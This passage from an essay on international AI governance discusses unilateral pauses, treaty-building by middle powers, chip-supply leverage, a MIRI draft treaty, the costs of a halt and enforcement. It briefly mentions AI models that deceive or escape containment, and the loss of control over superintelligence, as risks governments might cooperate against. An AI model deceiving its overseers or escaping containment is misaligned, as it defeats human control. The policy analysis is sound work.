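A government can, without anyone else's agreement, require more testing, slow its own companies down and publish what they learn about keeping AI under control. Rendall and colleagues argue that this could make every country safer, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

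The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful as a weapon, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Governments might therefore be more willing to share ways of detecting deception by a model or containing one that has escaped than to share everything they know about alignment.

A country that stopped AGI development alone would not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause would gain perhaps a couple of years before others caught up. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, says a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It notes that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion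 in investment. The risk of being overtaken is a good reason for a country not to pause alone for decades, but a much weaker reason not to pause for a few weeks to fix a particular fault.

Restraint by one country can also help bring about a treaty. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the convention that banned them opened for signature in 1972. But his example did not stop the Soviet Union from running a secret programme. Scientists have also voluntarily limited their own work. At Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But there were relatively few of them, and they were not competing for an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

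Middle powers can try to push the United States and China into an agreement. Ireland began campaigning against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, ten years before the NPT, although the treaty succeeded only once the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 ban on landmines, which the United States, China and Russia never joined. That treaty still reduced the number of mines in the world, but a ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would achieve very little.

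Some middle powers could use their place in the chip supply chain as leverage. The Dutch government could threaten to stop the sale and repair of chipmaking machines, and South Korea could threaten to stop selling memory chips. Carrying out either threat would slow the supply of new chips but leave existing data centres running, and it would badly hurt the country that did it. Taiwan could cooperate with a treaty without signing it. It isn't a party to the NPT but allows international inspections of its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States, and the MIRI draft suggests something similar for AI.

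That draft gives other countries no vote at the start. The United States and China would use access to AI infrastructure or, if necessary, sanctions to bring them in. Middle powers that want to influence the terms therefore have a reason to act before the two countries settle them.

### Power, lost benefits and enforcement

Anyone given authority to control AI could abuse that authority. Under the MIRI draft, two governments could veto AI projects anywhere in the coalition, and officials would track where some researchers worked. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This assumes that someone can build a superintelligence that obeys. People who think superintelligence is far off will object that the draft would certainly reduce freedom now to protect against a speculative tyranny. The concern about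 abuse applies more strongly to a joint project, which would deliberately build the most powerful system in the world and put one body in charge of it. The cartel would interfere less with ordinary people, but Vaynman and Volpe note that safety rules can also protect the leading companies from new competitors.

A halt would also delay cures and economic growth. If more advanced AI would prevent ten million early deaths a year, a 20-year halt would mean 200 million early deaths that AI could have prevented. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is 800 million lives, so the halt saves lives on balance if it removes more than a quarter of the risk. If the chance is only 1%, the expected loss is 80 million, and the halt would lead to more deaths than it prevents even if it removed all the risk. Supporters would add that extinction also prevents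 future generations from existing, and that medical AI could continue during a halt. Opponents would say that nobody knows how long a halt "until it is safe" would last.

The objection about enforcement is the hardest to answer, because no court can compel the United States or China to comply. Naval and nuclear treaties had the same weakness, and they worked best when each side could see a violation in time to respond. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers scrapped dozens of warships. Japan gave two years' notice in 1934 that it would leave, and a new battleship took years to build, so the other powers had time to respond. By contrast, a large AI training run might take a month. A treaty on AGI would therefore be easiest to enforce while a dangerous project still needed huge data centres and a long time to get ahead. Better algorithms and the spread of chips make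 both conditions less likely to hold every year, which is why Scher and colleagues want governments to stop development well before anyone knows exactly where the danger begins.
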